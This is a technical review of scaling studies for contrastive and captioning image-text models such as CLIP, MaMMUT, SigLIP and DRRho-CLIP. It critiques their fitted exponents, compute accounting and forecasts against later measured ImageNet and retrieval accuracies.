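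MaMMUT overtakes CLIP much earlier here, at about 10⁹ GFLOPs. Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that the additional training may explain this. Predicting a caption word by word, with access to every image patch, may also teach the encoder more about where things are than matching one vector per image does.

They cite the exponents, 0.357 for MaMMUT and 0.209 for CLIP, as evidence that MaMMUT scales more strongly, although they warn in their appendix that exponents alone can't show this when the curves have floors. At 10¹¹ GFLOPs, the local slope is -0.034 for CLIP and -0.028 for MaMMUT, so CLIP's error is already falling slightly faster. On the fitted curves, MaMMUT's lead shrinks from 2.5 points at 10¹⁰ GFLOPs to 1.3 at 5 × 10¹¹, near the largest run tested. MaMMUT is the better choice for segmentation throughout this range above the point where the curves cross, but these fits don't show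 that it scales better.

### SigLIP on the same data

Nezhurina and colleagues found that SigLIP's ImageNet curve is similar to or slightly worse than CLIP's. They write that this contradicts recent claims that SigLIP is a better vision encoder.

Zhai and colleagues' main claim was narrower. They compared the two losses on the same data, Google's private WebLI collection, and found that the sigmoid helps with small batches. These are their ImageNet accuracies for B/16 models:

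| Batch size | Sigmoid, 3 billion samples | Softmax, 3 billion | Sigmoid, 9 billion | Softmax, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 51.5% | 47.7% | | |
| 4,000 | 65.3% | 63.8% | 68.4% | 66.6% |
| 8,000 | 68.6% | 66.6% | 70.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,000 | 69.9% | 69.9% | 73.4% | 72.9% |
| 98,000 | 69.5% | 69.7% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| 307,000 | | | 71.6% | 72.6% |

The sigmoid's lead over the softmax is almost 4 points at a batch size of 512 and disappears by 32,000 in the shorter runs. In the five repeated runs at that batch size, the sigmoid averaged 70.1% and the softmax 69.9%. Nezhurina and colleagues' best large CLIP models used batches of about 16,000 to 91,000, a range in which Zhai and colleagues found little or no difference, so the two studies agree at this scale.

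The two papers' results may conflict for small runs. SigLIP's curve shows no benefit from the sigmoid in runs of up to 128 million samples, even though the best CLIP models there used batches of 512 to 8,192, sizes at which the sigmoid might be expected to help. One possible reason is that Nezhurina and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each run, while Zhai and colleagues mostly kept one default, which may have suited the softmax less well at small batch sizes. Another is that the sigmoid's advantage appears only in long runs with small batches. Nezhurina and colleagues list their settings for CLIP and MaMMUT but not for SigLIP, so it isn't clear how directly the small runs test the claim.

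Another of Zhai and colleagues' tables compares released models. SigLIP's B/16 scores 76.2% and the OpenCLIP B/16 scores 70.2%, but SigLIP trained on WebLI for 40 billion samples and the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B for 34 billion. In the matched comparison above, the choice of loss made a difference of at most half a point at the batch size SigLIP used, so most of the six-point gap must come from the data and the rest of the training recipe.

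Two other claims for the sigmoid loss remain untested. Zhai and colleagues report that it uses less memory, so that four of Google's TPU chips could hold a batch of 4,096 instead of 2,048, an advantage that plots of error against operations can't show. They also found that it is more robust to corrupted training pairs. Zero-shot accuracy is also only an indirect test of a vision encoder, since many developers discard the text encoder and connect the image encoder to a language model.

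### CoCa and Cap

MaMMUT did better than CoCa at the same compute, although both combine contrastive and captioning losses. Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that MaMMUT's simpler text network, which shares all its weights between the two tasks, may be preferable. The fitted curves allow for CoCa overtaking CLIP, but there were too few small CoCa runs to extrapolate reliably.

Yu and colleagues reported that CoCa, which adds a captioning loss to contrastive training, raised ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6% but took 18% more computing time. At that error, CLIP's curve on DataComp has a slope of about -0.14, so 18% more compute should raise accuracy by about 0.7 points without any captioning loss. CoCa's advantage at equal compute would then be only 0.2 points. CoCa's training text also included the labels of JFT-3B, a large private set of classified images, so learning to caption those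 images amounted to learning to classify them. DataComp has no such labels, so captioning may help ImageNet accuracy less there.

Cap did worse than both CLIP and MaMMUT, but this comparison changes the scoring method as well as the training. Because Cap has no text vector, it can classify an image only by calculating how likely it would be to write each class name as the caption. For ImageNet, that means scoring 50,000 images against 1,000 names, which requires running the text network on 50 million pairs. CLIP encodes the names once and reuses the vectors. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that similarity scoring takes less compute and is much more accurate, and that a contrastive loss is important for zero-shot classification.

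That doesn't mean captioning produces worse image encoders. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, trained captioning and contrastive models on the same billion pairs with nearly the same computing time. They then froze the image encoders and trained a new text encoder for each one with a contrastive loss, so that both could use similarity scoring. Their captioning model was CapPa, a variant of Cap that predicts all the words of a caption at once for three-quarters of the training examples, which forces it to rely on the image. After 12 billion samples of this second stage, the ImageNet accuracies were:

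| Image encoder | CapPa | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| L/14 | 77.5% | 76.6% |

With the same scoring method, captioning matched contrastive training at the smaller size and did slightly better at the larger one, though the contrastive encoders kept a small lead on retrieval. The second stage requires extra compute, so these results don't show where Cap would fall on a compute plot, but they suggest that much of its deficit there comes from the scoring method.

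The gap between captioning and contrastive training also depends on the image encoder. Tschannen and colleagues found that captioning trailed by the most on ImageNet when the encoder was a ResNet-50. The gap was smaller with a vision transformer and narrowed further with smaller patches. Radford and colleagues had used a ResNet-50 kind of encoder when they chose the contrastive objective for its efficiency.

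Captioning models do better than contrastive ones on other tests. In SugarCrepe, a model must choose between a true caption and a slightly altered one. When the alteration swapped two parts of the sentence, the B/16 Cap model chose correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the matched contrastive model and 68.6% for OpenCLIP's G/14, a much larger contrastive model. Contrastive models seldom need to use word order during training, because the wrong captions in a batch usually describe entirely different images.

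## Comparing training with and without a reference model

DRRho-CLIP uses a second, already trained CLIP model, called the reference model, to modify CLIP's loss. Wei and colleagues, who developed the method, report that it has a better scaling exponent than ordinary CLIP training, meaning that its error falls faster as compute increases.

### How the reference model enters the loss

A training example is most useful if the new model does badly on it and a trained model does well. A high loss alone is a poor guide, because an image with the wrong caption has a high loss under any model. DRRho-CLIP therefore subtracts the reference model's loss on the same example:

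ℓ̂(z) = ℓ(z) - ℓ_ref(z)

Here z is the example, ℓ is the new model's loss and ℓ_ref is the reference model's. Each example then gets the weight

pᵢ = exp(ℓ̂ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓ̂ⱼ/τ)

so the examples with the largest gap between the two losses count most. The temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour them. The formula comes from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the worst average loss that any reweighting of the examples could produce, with a penalty for weights that are far from equal.

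In CLIP training, the weights apply to wrong captions for an image and wrong images for a caption. The loss for image i and wrong caption j is sᵢⱼ - sᵢᵢ, the similarity of the wrong caption minus that of the right one. In the earlier three-pair batch, the bus photo had a similarity of 0.3 to the dog caption, 0.4 to the bus caption and 0.1 to the soup caption, so its losses are -0.1 for the dog caption and -0.3 for the soup caption. With τ = 0.1, training without a reference model puts 88% of the weight on the dog caption.

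Suppose a reference model scores the same photo's similarity to the three captions as 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Its losses are -0.3 and -0.2, the shifted losses are 0.2 and -0.1, and the dog caption's share rises to 95%. If the reference similarities were 0.35, 0.4 and 0.1 instead, perhaps because there is a dog at the bus stop, the dog caption's share would fall to 38%. Training would then push the photo less strongly away from the dog caption, which partly fits it.

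The full loss compares each image with every caption in the dataset, which is too many to process at each step. The algorithm instead stores a running average for every image and caption and updates it whenever that item appears in a batch. FastCLIP, an earlier method from the same group, does this without a reference model. To save compute, Wei and colleagues ran the reference model over the training data once and stored its vectors.

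### Why lower variance should help

If the loss varies a lot from example to example, its average over the training set is a noisy estimate of its average over new data, and training may pick a model that fits only the training set. Subtracting the reference model's loss on each example removes the variation that the two models share, such as the high loss of a vague caption. In the bound that Wei and colleagues derive, the main term in the excess loss on new data is proportional to √(Var/n), where Var is the variance of the loss after this subtraction and n is the number of examples. They measured the variance on 200,000 training pairs. For images, it was 0.0045 with a reference and 0.0073 without one, and for captions, it was 0.0041 with and 0.0070 without. At these variances, training with a reference needs only about 60% as much data to make the term equally small. In two experiments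 on datasets of 9 and 12 million pairs, DRRho-CLIP did about as well with half the data as FastCLIP did with all of it.

By this argument, lower variance doesn't improve the exponent, because it only multiplies the term by a constant, and the term still shrinks as 1/√n. A second bound does change the rate, since a new model needs only about √m examples to match a reference model trained on m. But this bound covers only matching a reference of the same architecture, and it leaves out constants that are enormous for a network of CLIP's size. So it doesn't follow that 20,000 pairs could replace the 400 million used to train OpenAI's model.

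### The scaling experiment

Wei and colleagues fitted E = α · C^β to ImageNet error, with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 as the reference in every DRRho-CLIP run. They trained three model sizes for four lengths with batches of 5,120 pairs, and took the compute per pair from OpenCLIP's model profile. That gives these twelve settings, in units of 10¹⁰ GMAC:

| Model | 0.32 billion samples | 0.64 billion | 1.28 billion | 2.56 billion |
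|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| B/16 | 0.66 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| L/14 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11 | 22 |

The researchers chose whichever DFN subset gave the lowest error, from subsets of 144 to 624 million pairs. They did the same for ordinary CLIP training with OpenCLIP and found that DRRho-CLIP had a more negative β.

The values of β appear only in the plot of the two lines. The text and appendix don't include the error values used in the fits or an uncertainty interval for either slope, so readers can't recalculate the difference or test whether it exceeds the noise.

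The twelve settings span a 95-fold range of compute. If the runs scatter around their fitted line by about 3%, as the six selected runs of Cherti and colleagues did, the design could detect a difference between the exponents of about 0.02 or more. Comparing the two methods at each setting could lower that threshold to about 0.006, provided that the only remaining scatter is the kind seen between identical runs.

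Wei and colleagues also don't mention restricting the fit to the compute frontier. L/14 on 320 million samples used about as much compute as B/16 on 1.28 billion, and one of them must be a worse choice for that amount of compute, so a line through all the settings partly measures how well each method performs with a badly chosen model size. The fit has no error floor either, which matters more for extending the two lines than for comparing them over the same range.

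### What the baseline leaves mixed together

OpenCLIP differs from DRRho-CLIP in more than the reference model, since it compares each image only with the captions in its batch. The published results at a single scale help to separate the changes. All of these B/16 models saw 1.28 billion samples from a DFN subset of 192 million pairs. The last two columns, calculated here, give the compute each alternative would need to match the best DRRho-CLIP model, relative to what it used:

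| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Multiplier at exponent -0.15 | Multiplier at exponent -0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, batch of 5,120 | 66.94% | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| FastCLIP | 67.37% | 1.36 | 1.52 |
| CLIP from DFN's developers, batch of 8,192 | 67.8% | 1.24 | 1.35 |
| DRRho-CLIP, learned temperature | 68.17% | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| DRRho-CLIP, fixed temperature | 68.84% | | |

Of the two exponents, -0.15 is more suitable because it is about the slope of Nezhurina and colleagues' CLIP curve on DataComp at this compute. With that exponent, the 1.9-point lead over OpenCLIP corresponds to using about 1.5 times the compute. The lead is much larger than the differences between identical runs, so the improvement is real at this scale.

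Only part of the gain clearly comes from the reference model. Switching from OpenCLIP to FastCLIP adds 0.43 points, using the reference model adds 0.80, and fixing the temperature at 0.01 adds 0.67. The fixed temperature may help only because of the reference model, but the table has no FastCLIP run with the same fixed temperature to check this.

The batch size could also affect the slopes. In the softmax runs of Zhai and colleagues, when the samples seen tripled, the error fell with a slope of -0.096 at a batch size of 32,000 but only -0.073 at 4,000. Small batches hold ordinary CLIP training back more in long runs than in short ones. DRRho-CLIP uses running averages to reduce this dependence on batch size, so at a fixed batch of 5,120 it could have the steeper line even if the reference model contributed nothing to the slope. Fitting a curve to FastCLIP, or giving OpenCLIP larger batches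 in its longer runs, would test this.

### Counting the reference model's compute

OpenAI trained the reference model on about 12.8 billion samples, which comes to 9.5 × 10¹⁰ GMAC. This is 3.6 times the compute of the B/16 run above and 40 times that of the smallest run in the scaling experiment. The profile-based compute figures do not include the reference model's training.

To see what including it would do, assume that both methods have an exponent of -0.15 and that DRRho-CLIP's error is always 5.7% lower, as it is for B/16. The B/16 error in this table is measured, and the other errors follow from the assumption:

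| DRRho-CLIP run | Own compute (GMAC) | Compute with reference | Its error | Ordinary CLIP at the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, 0.32 billion samples | 2.4 × 10⁹ | 9.7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.447 | 0.272 |
| B/16, 1.28 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.312 | 0.263 |
| L/14, 2.56 billion | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.226 | 0.227 |

The curve moves to the right and becomes much steeper. The range of compute shrinks from 95-fold to 3.3-fold while the errors stay the same, so the slope between the endpoints changes from -0.15 to -0.57. On these axes, DRRho-CLIP would have a very steep exponent but do worse than ordinary training almost everywhere. It breaks even at about 2 × 10¹¹ GMAC, which only the largest run exceeds. A laboratory that trained the reference itself and used it for B/16 runs like the one above would recover the compute on the eighth run.

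Whether to count the compute used to train the reference model depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer choosing how to train the next model can leave out the compute for OpenAI's model, because its weights are public and that compute has already been used. The developer then counts only the compute needed to produce the stored vectors. For 192 million pairs, this adds less than 2% to the B/16 run, since the reference model needs no backward pass. It could add about 15% to the smallest run, unless other runs use the same vectors.

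The compute used to train the reference model should be counted if the question is how efficiently a method turns compute into accuracy, or if no suitable public model exists, as might happen with medical scans. Compute should also be counted consistently, and both lines in the scaling experiment leave out the compute that went into DFN's filter model.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the possibilities for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher. Their total is

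compute = 3 · F_S · D_S + F_T · (δ₁ · D_S + δ₂ · 3 · D_T)

where F is the operations in a forward pass for one token, D is the number of training tokens, and S and T stand for student and teacher. Setting δ₁ to 1 counts the teacher's forward passes during the student's training, and setting δ₂ to 1 counts the teacher's own training. With both at 0, the teacher is free.

In their experiments, which used language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, the result depended on whether they counted the teacher's training compute. When they did, ordinary training always gave the lower loss for the same total compute. When the teacher already existed, distillation did better up to a level of compute that rose with the student's size, after which ordinary training caught up. A better scaling exponent would instead make the advantage grow with compute. DRRho-CLIP may not behave the same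 way, because it still trains on the true captions and so isn't limited to the reference model's accuracy. Its B/16 model reached 68.84% with a reference model that scores 63.32%.

The comparison changes again when measured in GPU-hours. Wei and colleagues report 376 GPU-hours for their B/16 model and an estimated 6,356 for OpenAI's B/32, about 17 times as many. However, the first figure is for H100s and the second is for V100s, which are several years older. DRRho-CLIP's total again excludes the reference model's hours.

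### Information from another dataset

Ordinary CLIP training on DFN uses only the DFN pairs, while DRRho-CLIP also uses OpenAI's 400 million private pairs indirectly, through OpenAI's model. Since OpenAI's selection favoured ImageNet's subjects, that model should help especially on ImageNet. On the 192 million pairs, DRRho-CLIP's error was 5.7% lower than OpenCLIP's on ImageNet but only 1.4% lower on average across DataComp's 38 tests.

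A smaller experiment removes the outside information. Wei and colleagues trained a B/32 reference on the same 12 million pairs as the target, a B/16. These are the target's accuracies:

| Reference for the B/16 target | Reference's accuracy | Learned temperature | Fixed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FastCLIP) | | 43.49% | |
| B/32 trained on the same pairs | 36.27% | 46.31% | 37.65% |
| OpenAI's B/32 | 63.32% | 49.81% | 49.91% |

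With a learned temperature, the homemade reference model improves results by 2.8 points, compared with 6.3 for OpenAI's. Somewhat under half of the gain remains without outside data, which is good evidence that the weighting itself helps, even when the reference is worse than the target. The fixed temperature that works well with OpenAI's model hurts results with the homemade one, so anyone using a weak reference has to tune the temperature.

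The gain was also larger on the small dataset. DRRho-CLIP's error was 15% lower than OpenCLIP's after training on 320 million samples from the 12 million pairs, but only 5.7% lower after 1.28 billion samples from the 192 million. The gap therefore narrowed with more compute, whereas a better exponent would widen it. The two cases don't form a scaling curve, because training repeated each pair about 27 times on the smaller dataset and about seven times on the larger one. They suggest that a reference model is most useful when training data are scarce.

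### Selecting data with a reference model

Other methods use a reference model to choose which pairs to train on. Evans, Pathak and colleagues (2023), in *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, score each candidate by the same difference of losses and count the full cost of doing so. Selection saves compute only if

β · (3F_learn + ρ · F_act) + 3F_ref < 3F_learn

where F_learn, F_act and F_ref are the costs of a forward pass for training, scoring and the reference model. β is the share of the usual training updates that the method needs, and ρ is the number of pairs scored for each one used. They kept the scoring costs down by using models much smaller than the one in training. Their methods needed about half the usual updates, but the saving in total compute was at most 25%.

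JEST, short for joint example selection, chooses whole batches, since the difficulty of a pair in contrastive training depends on the others around it. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, build each batch in 16 steps from a pool several times larger, scoring the remaining candidates against the pairs already chosen. They compared their B/16 models with a SigLIP B/16 trained on 40 billion samples:

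| Method | Samples | Compute per update | Total compute | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 40 billion | 100% | 100% | 76.7% |
| JEST++ | 4 billion | 233% | 23% | 76.9% |
| Flexi-JEST++ | 4 billion | 110% | 11% | 75.8% |

Flexi-JEST++ scores candidates at a lower image resolution, and its lead over SigLIP is in the average score across several tests. The compute totals are the number of samples multiplied by the compute per update, so they leave out the training of the reference model. Training a reference model of the same size on 2 billion samples would raise Flexi-JEST++ from 11% to 16% of SigLIP's compute, cutting the saving from ninefold to about sixfold. The totals also leave out the compute another model used to write captions for the reference model's training set.

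In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, JEST did far worse than ordinary training, with 56.4% on ImageNet against 66.9%. Part of the reason is probably that they matched compute across methods, which left JEST with fewer training pairs. Their figures are consistent with JEST training on roughly 480 million selected pairs and the others on 1.28 billion. The choice of reference model may matter more. In the original study, a reference trained on strictly curated data improved average accuracy by 2.7 points, but one trained on weakly filtered data improved it by only 0.3. DFN is already heavily filtered, and the references in the comparison were trained on OpenAI's data or on DFN itself, so none had learned from much better data than JEST was selecting from. The original results on less filtered data can therefore still hold.

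### Distillation

Wei and colleagues also compared DRRho-CLIP with distillation, again for B/16 models on the 192 million pairs:

| Method | B/16 reference (76.2%) | L/14 reference (81.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| DRRho-CLIP | 69.19% | 68.69% |
| FastCLIP with distillation | 69.15% | 68.85% |
| DRRho-CLIP with distillation | 69.50% | 69.25% |

With these reference models, weighting and distillation are about equally good, and combining them adds a few tenths of a point. With OpenAI's weaker B/32, distillation was turned off for every method because it didn't help, so DRRho-CLIP's lead over "distillation" there is a lead over training without a teacher. On the 12 million pairs, however, distilling from the same B/32 gave 53.2%, compared with 49.95% for DRRho-CLIP.

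Better reference models hardly improved DRRho-CLIP. Replacing OpenAI's B/32 with its L/14 raised the reference's accuracy by 18 points but left the new model's accuracy almost unchanged, even though training the L/14 had used about 43 times as much compute as the new model's training run. Scaling up the reference along with the new model may therefore do little to keep the advantage growing. Busbridge and colleagues saw a related effect in language models, where student models eventually got worse as their teacher models improved.

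Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about large references. They show mathematically that training on pairs the reference handles easily is a form of distillation, in which the targets combine the reference's predictions with the true pairings. From this they argue that the reference should be larger than the model it guides, and they report that selection scales better with training compute than ordinary distillation does. They want small models that need little compute to run, so they plot accuracy against inference compute. This is reasonable for a model that will process billions of images, but the plot omits the compute the reference requires.

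### Can a reference change the exponent in theory?

Results for simpler models are mixed. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (2024) studies linear regression in which a student model learns from a teacher model's labels. Even with the best possible teacher, the student's error falls at the same rate as in ordinary training, so the teacher improves only the prefactor. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds cases in which the student's error falls faster than the teacher's. The student's error can fall at the best possible rate even when the teacher's doesn't fall with more data.

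A better exponent is therefore possible in principle, but the theory doesn't establish whether DRRho-CLIP has one. In both analyses the student learns from the teacher's labels, whereas DRRho-CLIP keeps the original pairs and changes their weights. The analyses also compare the student with its teacher, and a student that improves faster than its teacher may not improve faster than the same student trained on true labels.

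### Follow-up work

No independent group appears to have replicated the two fitted lines. Optimization-AI's code release, *DRRho-CLIP*, provides one trained model and scripts for training B/16 on the 192 million pairs with either DRRho-CLIP or FastCLIP. These are enough to check the single-scale result in about two days on eight GPUs. The release includes the scaling result only as a plot.

*NeuCLIP* (Wei, Lin and Yang, 2025), a later paper from the same group, identifies a problem for larger runs. FastCLIP's running averages go out of date between visits to the same image, and the resulting optimization error grows with the ratio of dataset size to batch size. DRRho-CLIP uses the same kind of averages. With batches of 5,120, the ratio is about 28,000 for the smallest dataset in the scaling experiment, 122,000 for the largest, and 390,000 for the 2 billion pairs of the full DFN-2B. NeuCLIP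 replaces the stored averages with a small network that predicts them. The paper describes this change as separate from using a reference model, so the two could be combined.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides an example of a stronger test. It compares data selection methods for language models using 53 models per dataset over a thousandfold range of compute, and uses a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in the predicted accuracies. For DRRho-CLIP, the most informative addition would be a third line for FastCLIP on the existing twelve settings, which would separate the effect of the reference model from that of the running averages.

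## How well the fits predicted larger models

Developers have since trained several of the models whose accuracy the 2022 and 2025 studies predicted. The forecasts missed by a few tenths of a point in the closest cases and by 1.7 points in the worst. None of these runs used exactly the training recipe its forecast was based on.

### The 2022 forecasts for LAION-2B

Cherti and colleagues extended their LAION line to models as large as G/14 and to runs of up to 68 billion samples. They worked out each model's compute and read its error off the line, which assumes that the model is a good size for that compute. These are the main ImageNet forecasts:

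| Model and samples seen | Forecast | Measured later |
|---|---|---|
| g/14, 34 billion | 79.1% | 78.4% |
| G/14, 34 billion | 80.5% | 80.1%, with a different recipe |
| G/14, 68 billion | 81.9% | no matching run |

The g/14 result comes from LAION's *Model card for CLIP-ViT-g-14-laion2B-s34B-b88K*, which describes a run on 34.5 billion samples. The forecast was 0.7 points too high, a large miss given that the run used only about 1.5 times the compute of H/14. H/14 had already reached 78.0%, so predicting no improvement would have been closer. On the forecast line, g/14's 78.4% takes only about three-quarters of the compute it used.

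The g/14 model may have fallen short of the line because the line describes what happens when model size and training length grow together, so it overestimates the gain from training the same model for longer. After 13 billion samples, g/14 was almost exactly on the line, with 76.7% accuracy. Extending training to 34.5 billion samples lowered its error by 7%, while the line implies 10%. L/14 had shown the same pattern on LAION-2B, where its error fell by 8% between 13 and 34 billion samples.

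Cherti and colleagues gave no intervals for these forecasts. The six-run fit worked out by hand earlier gives 78.7% for g/14, with a 95% interval for a single new run of roughly 76% to 81%. The measured value is well inside that interval, but the interval is wide enough to include almost any result one might have expected. Rounding the exponent also affects a forecast this far out. The formula printed on Cherti and colleagues' plot uses an exponent of -0.11 and gives 78.2%, which differs from the published forecast because the exponent behind that forecast is closer to -0.111.

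### G/14 and the compute it actually used

OpenCLIP's code calls the G/14 model "ViT-bigG-14". The package page, *open clip torch*, and the project's description, *OpenCLIP*, both list it at 80.1% after 34 billion samples. The architecture matches G/14, since Wortsman's parameter counts, 1,845 million for the image encoder and 695 million for the text encoder, add up to the 2.54 billion in the 2022 profile table.

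The recipe was different, though. Besides dropping patches and averaging three sets of weights, as described earlier, the developers doubled the batch size to 160,000. Averaging alone took the model past 80%, as none of the three had scored above 79.45%. The compute was also well below what the forecast assumed. The following table uses the compute estimates for each phase from the section on model profiles and reads the 2022 line at those values:

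| Stage of G/14 training | Compute (GMAC) | 2022 line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion samples, half the patches dropped | 9.3 × 10¹² | 79.0% | 79.1% |
| 2 billion more samples, complete images | 1.04 × 10¹³ | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| Average of three checkpoints | 1.29 × 10¹³ | 79.7% | 80.1% |
| The forecast's recipe, 34 billion complete images | 1.81 × 10¹³ | 80.5% | no run |

At the compute the developers used, the fitted line was accurate to within 0.4 points. It was similarly accurate on MS-COCO image retrieval. The forecast for G/14 was 75.7%, but the line gives 75.0% at the lower compute used, and the model scored 74.9%.

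G/14's agreement with the fit is probably partly luck. It was trained with patch dropping and weight averaging, which should both give more accuracy per operation, so it should have beaten the fitted line clearly, but it only just did. With the plain recipe it might have fallen short, as g/14 did. The forecast for 68 billion samples remains untested, because *OpenCLIP* lists no LAION-2B model trained on more than 34 billion.

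### The 2025 forecasts at 12.8 billion samples

Nezhurina and colleagues fitted their curves to runs of up to 3.07 billion samples and used them to make forecasts for L/14 models trained on 12.8 billion samples from DataComp. For CLIP, they could check the forecast against a model that DataComp's developers had already released. For MaMMUT, they trained the model themselves and published it as openMaMMUT-L/14. The run took about a day and a half on 1,024 A100s, or 35,300 GPU-hours in total.

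| | CLIP L/14 | MaMMUT L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 79.6% | 82.0% |
| 95% interval | 78.8% to 80.4% | 81.5% to 82.6% |
| Measured | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| Measured error relative to forecast error | 2% higher | 9% higher |

MaMMUT is still the better model, but by 1.1 points instead of the predicted 2.4. Part of that lead comes from using 20% more compute for the same number of samples.

Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the gap between MaMMUT's predicted and actual performance to repeated data. The dataset has 1.4 billion pairs, so training on 12.8 billion samples takes about nine passes, while the runs used to fit the curve made at most about 2.2. But the CLIP model made just as many passes over the same dataset and its gap was a quarter as large, so repetition can explain the difference only if it harms MaMMUT more than CLIP.

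Repeating the data might lead to more memorisation in captioning than in contrastive training. A captioning model has to write the same caption for the same image on every pass, whereas a contrastive model compares the image with different wrong captions each time. Nobody has measured whether this matters at nine passes over a dataset of this size.

Two other results suggest that the MaMMUT curve was already too high before heavy repetition began. The largest MaMMUT run in the grid, H/14 on 3.07 billion samples, made only 2.2 passes and scored 79.4%, while the final fitted curve gives about 80.5% at that compute. CLIP's H/14 scored 78.4%, and its curve gives 78.3%. Subtracting the roughly one-point gap for MaMMUT H/14 from the 1.7 points leaves about 0.7 to explain, which is not far from CLIP's 0.4. The subtraction is rough, and the MaMMUT H/14 run may have had poor settings, but the result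 suggests that repetition was not the main cause.

The study's second fit, of error against samples seen, predicts 79.9% accuracy for MaMMUT at the same compute, with an interval of 79.5% to 80.4% that includes the measured 80.3%. This fit also assumes fresh data, so if nine passes over the data had seriously reduced accuracy, its forecast should also have been too high.

openMaMMUT-L/14 also used larger batches, of 180,224 pairs, about twice the largest batch among the frontier runs. The released CLIP model used batches of about 90,000, judging by its file name in *OpenCLIP*. MaMMUT therefore got half as many weight updates for the same number of samples, about 71,000 against 142,000. It isn't clear how much this hurt its performance, if at all.

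The cleanest test of the repetition explanation would be to train both L/14 models on 12.8 billion different pairs, but as Nezhurina and colleagues say, that requires a larger open dataset. A smaller experiment would train both models on 3.07 billion samples drawn from a random subset of 340 million pairs, which also gives nine passes. The existing L/14 runs, at 76.6% for CLIP and 78.4% for MaMMUT, would serve as controls. The two new runs would together need less than half the compute of openMaMMUT-L/14. If MaMMUT's error rose by much more than CLIP's, repetition would be a good explanation. If neither changed much, that explanation would be hard to defend, because repeating a small dataset should do at least as much harm as repeating a large one. Redoing the full run with batches of 90,000 would test the other difference, batch size.

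### Better data moved models off the old line

The best model in the 2022 study, an H/14 trained on 34 billion samples from LAION-2B, reached 78.0%. An L/14 trained on 12.8 billion samples from DataComp reached 79.2% with about a sixth of the compute. The line fitted to the LAION models predicts 73.4% for that much compute, almost six points too low.

L/14 scored 73.1% after 13 billion samples from LAION-2B, close to what the line predicts. With the architecture and the number of samples nearly unchanged, switching to DataComp raised L/14's score by about six points. B/16 gained slightly less, going from 68.1% on LAION-2B to the 73.5% that *OpenCLIP* lists for DataComp. The switch removed 23% of the error for L/14 and 17% for B/16.

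Nezhurina and colleagues collected results for L/14 models trained on several datasets, including MetaCLIP, an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's selection procedure on public web data. ImageNet-v2 is a second test set that researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure.

| Training data for L/14 | Samples seen | ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | MS-COCO image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
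| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| OpenAI's data | 12.8 billion | 75.5% | 69.8% | 60.0% |
| DataComp | 12.8 billion | 79.2% | 72.1% | 69.9% |
| MetaCLIP | 12.8 billion | 79.2% | 72.6% | 71.4% |
| DFN | 13 billion | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

DFN scores 6.2 points higher than LAION-2B, although the LAION model saw more than twice as many samples. Reaching DFN's 81.4% along the LAION line would take about 25 times the compute of the DFN run, and reaching DataComp's 79.2% would take about nine times. A laboratory that used the 2022 line to plan its next model would have bought more GPUs, when filtering its data would have been the better choice.

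DFN leads LAION-2B by 6.9 points on ImageNet-v2, slightly more than on ImageNet, so memorised test images are unlikely to explain the lead. It could still come from DFN's filter favouring photographs like ImageNet's, since the filter learned from ImageNet images and both test sets contain such photographs.

The old line predicted retrieval much more accurately. It gives 69.7% for a run the size of DataComp's L/14, which scored 69.9%. DataComp had deliberately selected images like ImageNet's, and ImageNet was the test on which the forecast failed. DFN, whose filter was also trained on MS-COCO, is above the line on both tests.

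Accuracy also depends on architecture. *OpenCLIP* lists ConvNeXt-XXLarge, which has a convolutional image encoder, at 79.5% after 34 billion samples from LAION-2B. That is about a point higher than g/14, which was trained on the same data and nearly the same number of samples, but with slightly smaller images.

### Where the strongest recent models lie

The models with the highest scores in *open clip torch* differ from the 2022 runs in nearly every respect. Meta's 2025 model, PE-Core bigG/14, reached 85.4% after 86 billion samples. Google's SigLIP 2, also from 2025, reached 85.0% with its largest encoder and 84.1% with a smaller one, after 40 billion samples each. An H/14 trained on a larger version of DFN reached 84.4% after 44 billion samples.

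Placing such models on a scaling curve requires their training compute, which depends on the image sizes used. Where a model finished training at a high resolution, the table below gives a range. The low end is the accuracy if all training used 224-pixel images, and the high end is the accuracy if all of it used the final size. The estimate for PE-Core also assumes that the model needs as many operations as OpenCLIP's G/14. The estimate for SigLIP 2 uses the L/16 model in Nezhurina and colleagues' comparison. That model processes 256 patches per image, as L/14 does, and the estimate leaves out the compute for SigLIP 2's additional training losses.

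| Model | Final image size | Measured | 2022 LAION line | 2025 DataComp curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | 256 pixels | 82.4% | 76.6% | 81.8% |
| DFN H/14 | 378 pixels | 84.4% | 78.7% to 81.0% | 83.1% to 84.3% |
| PE-Core bigG/14 | 448 pixels | 85.4% | 82.4% to 84.9% | 85.0% to 86.0% |

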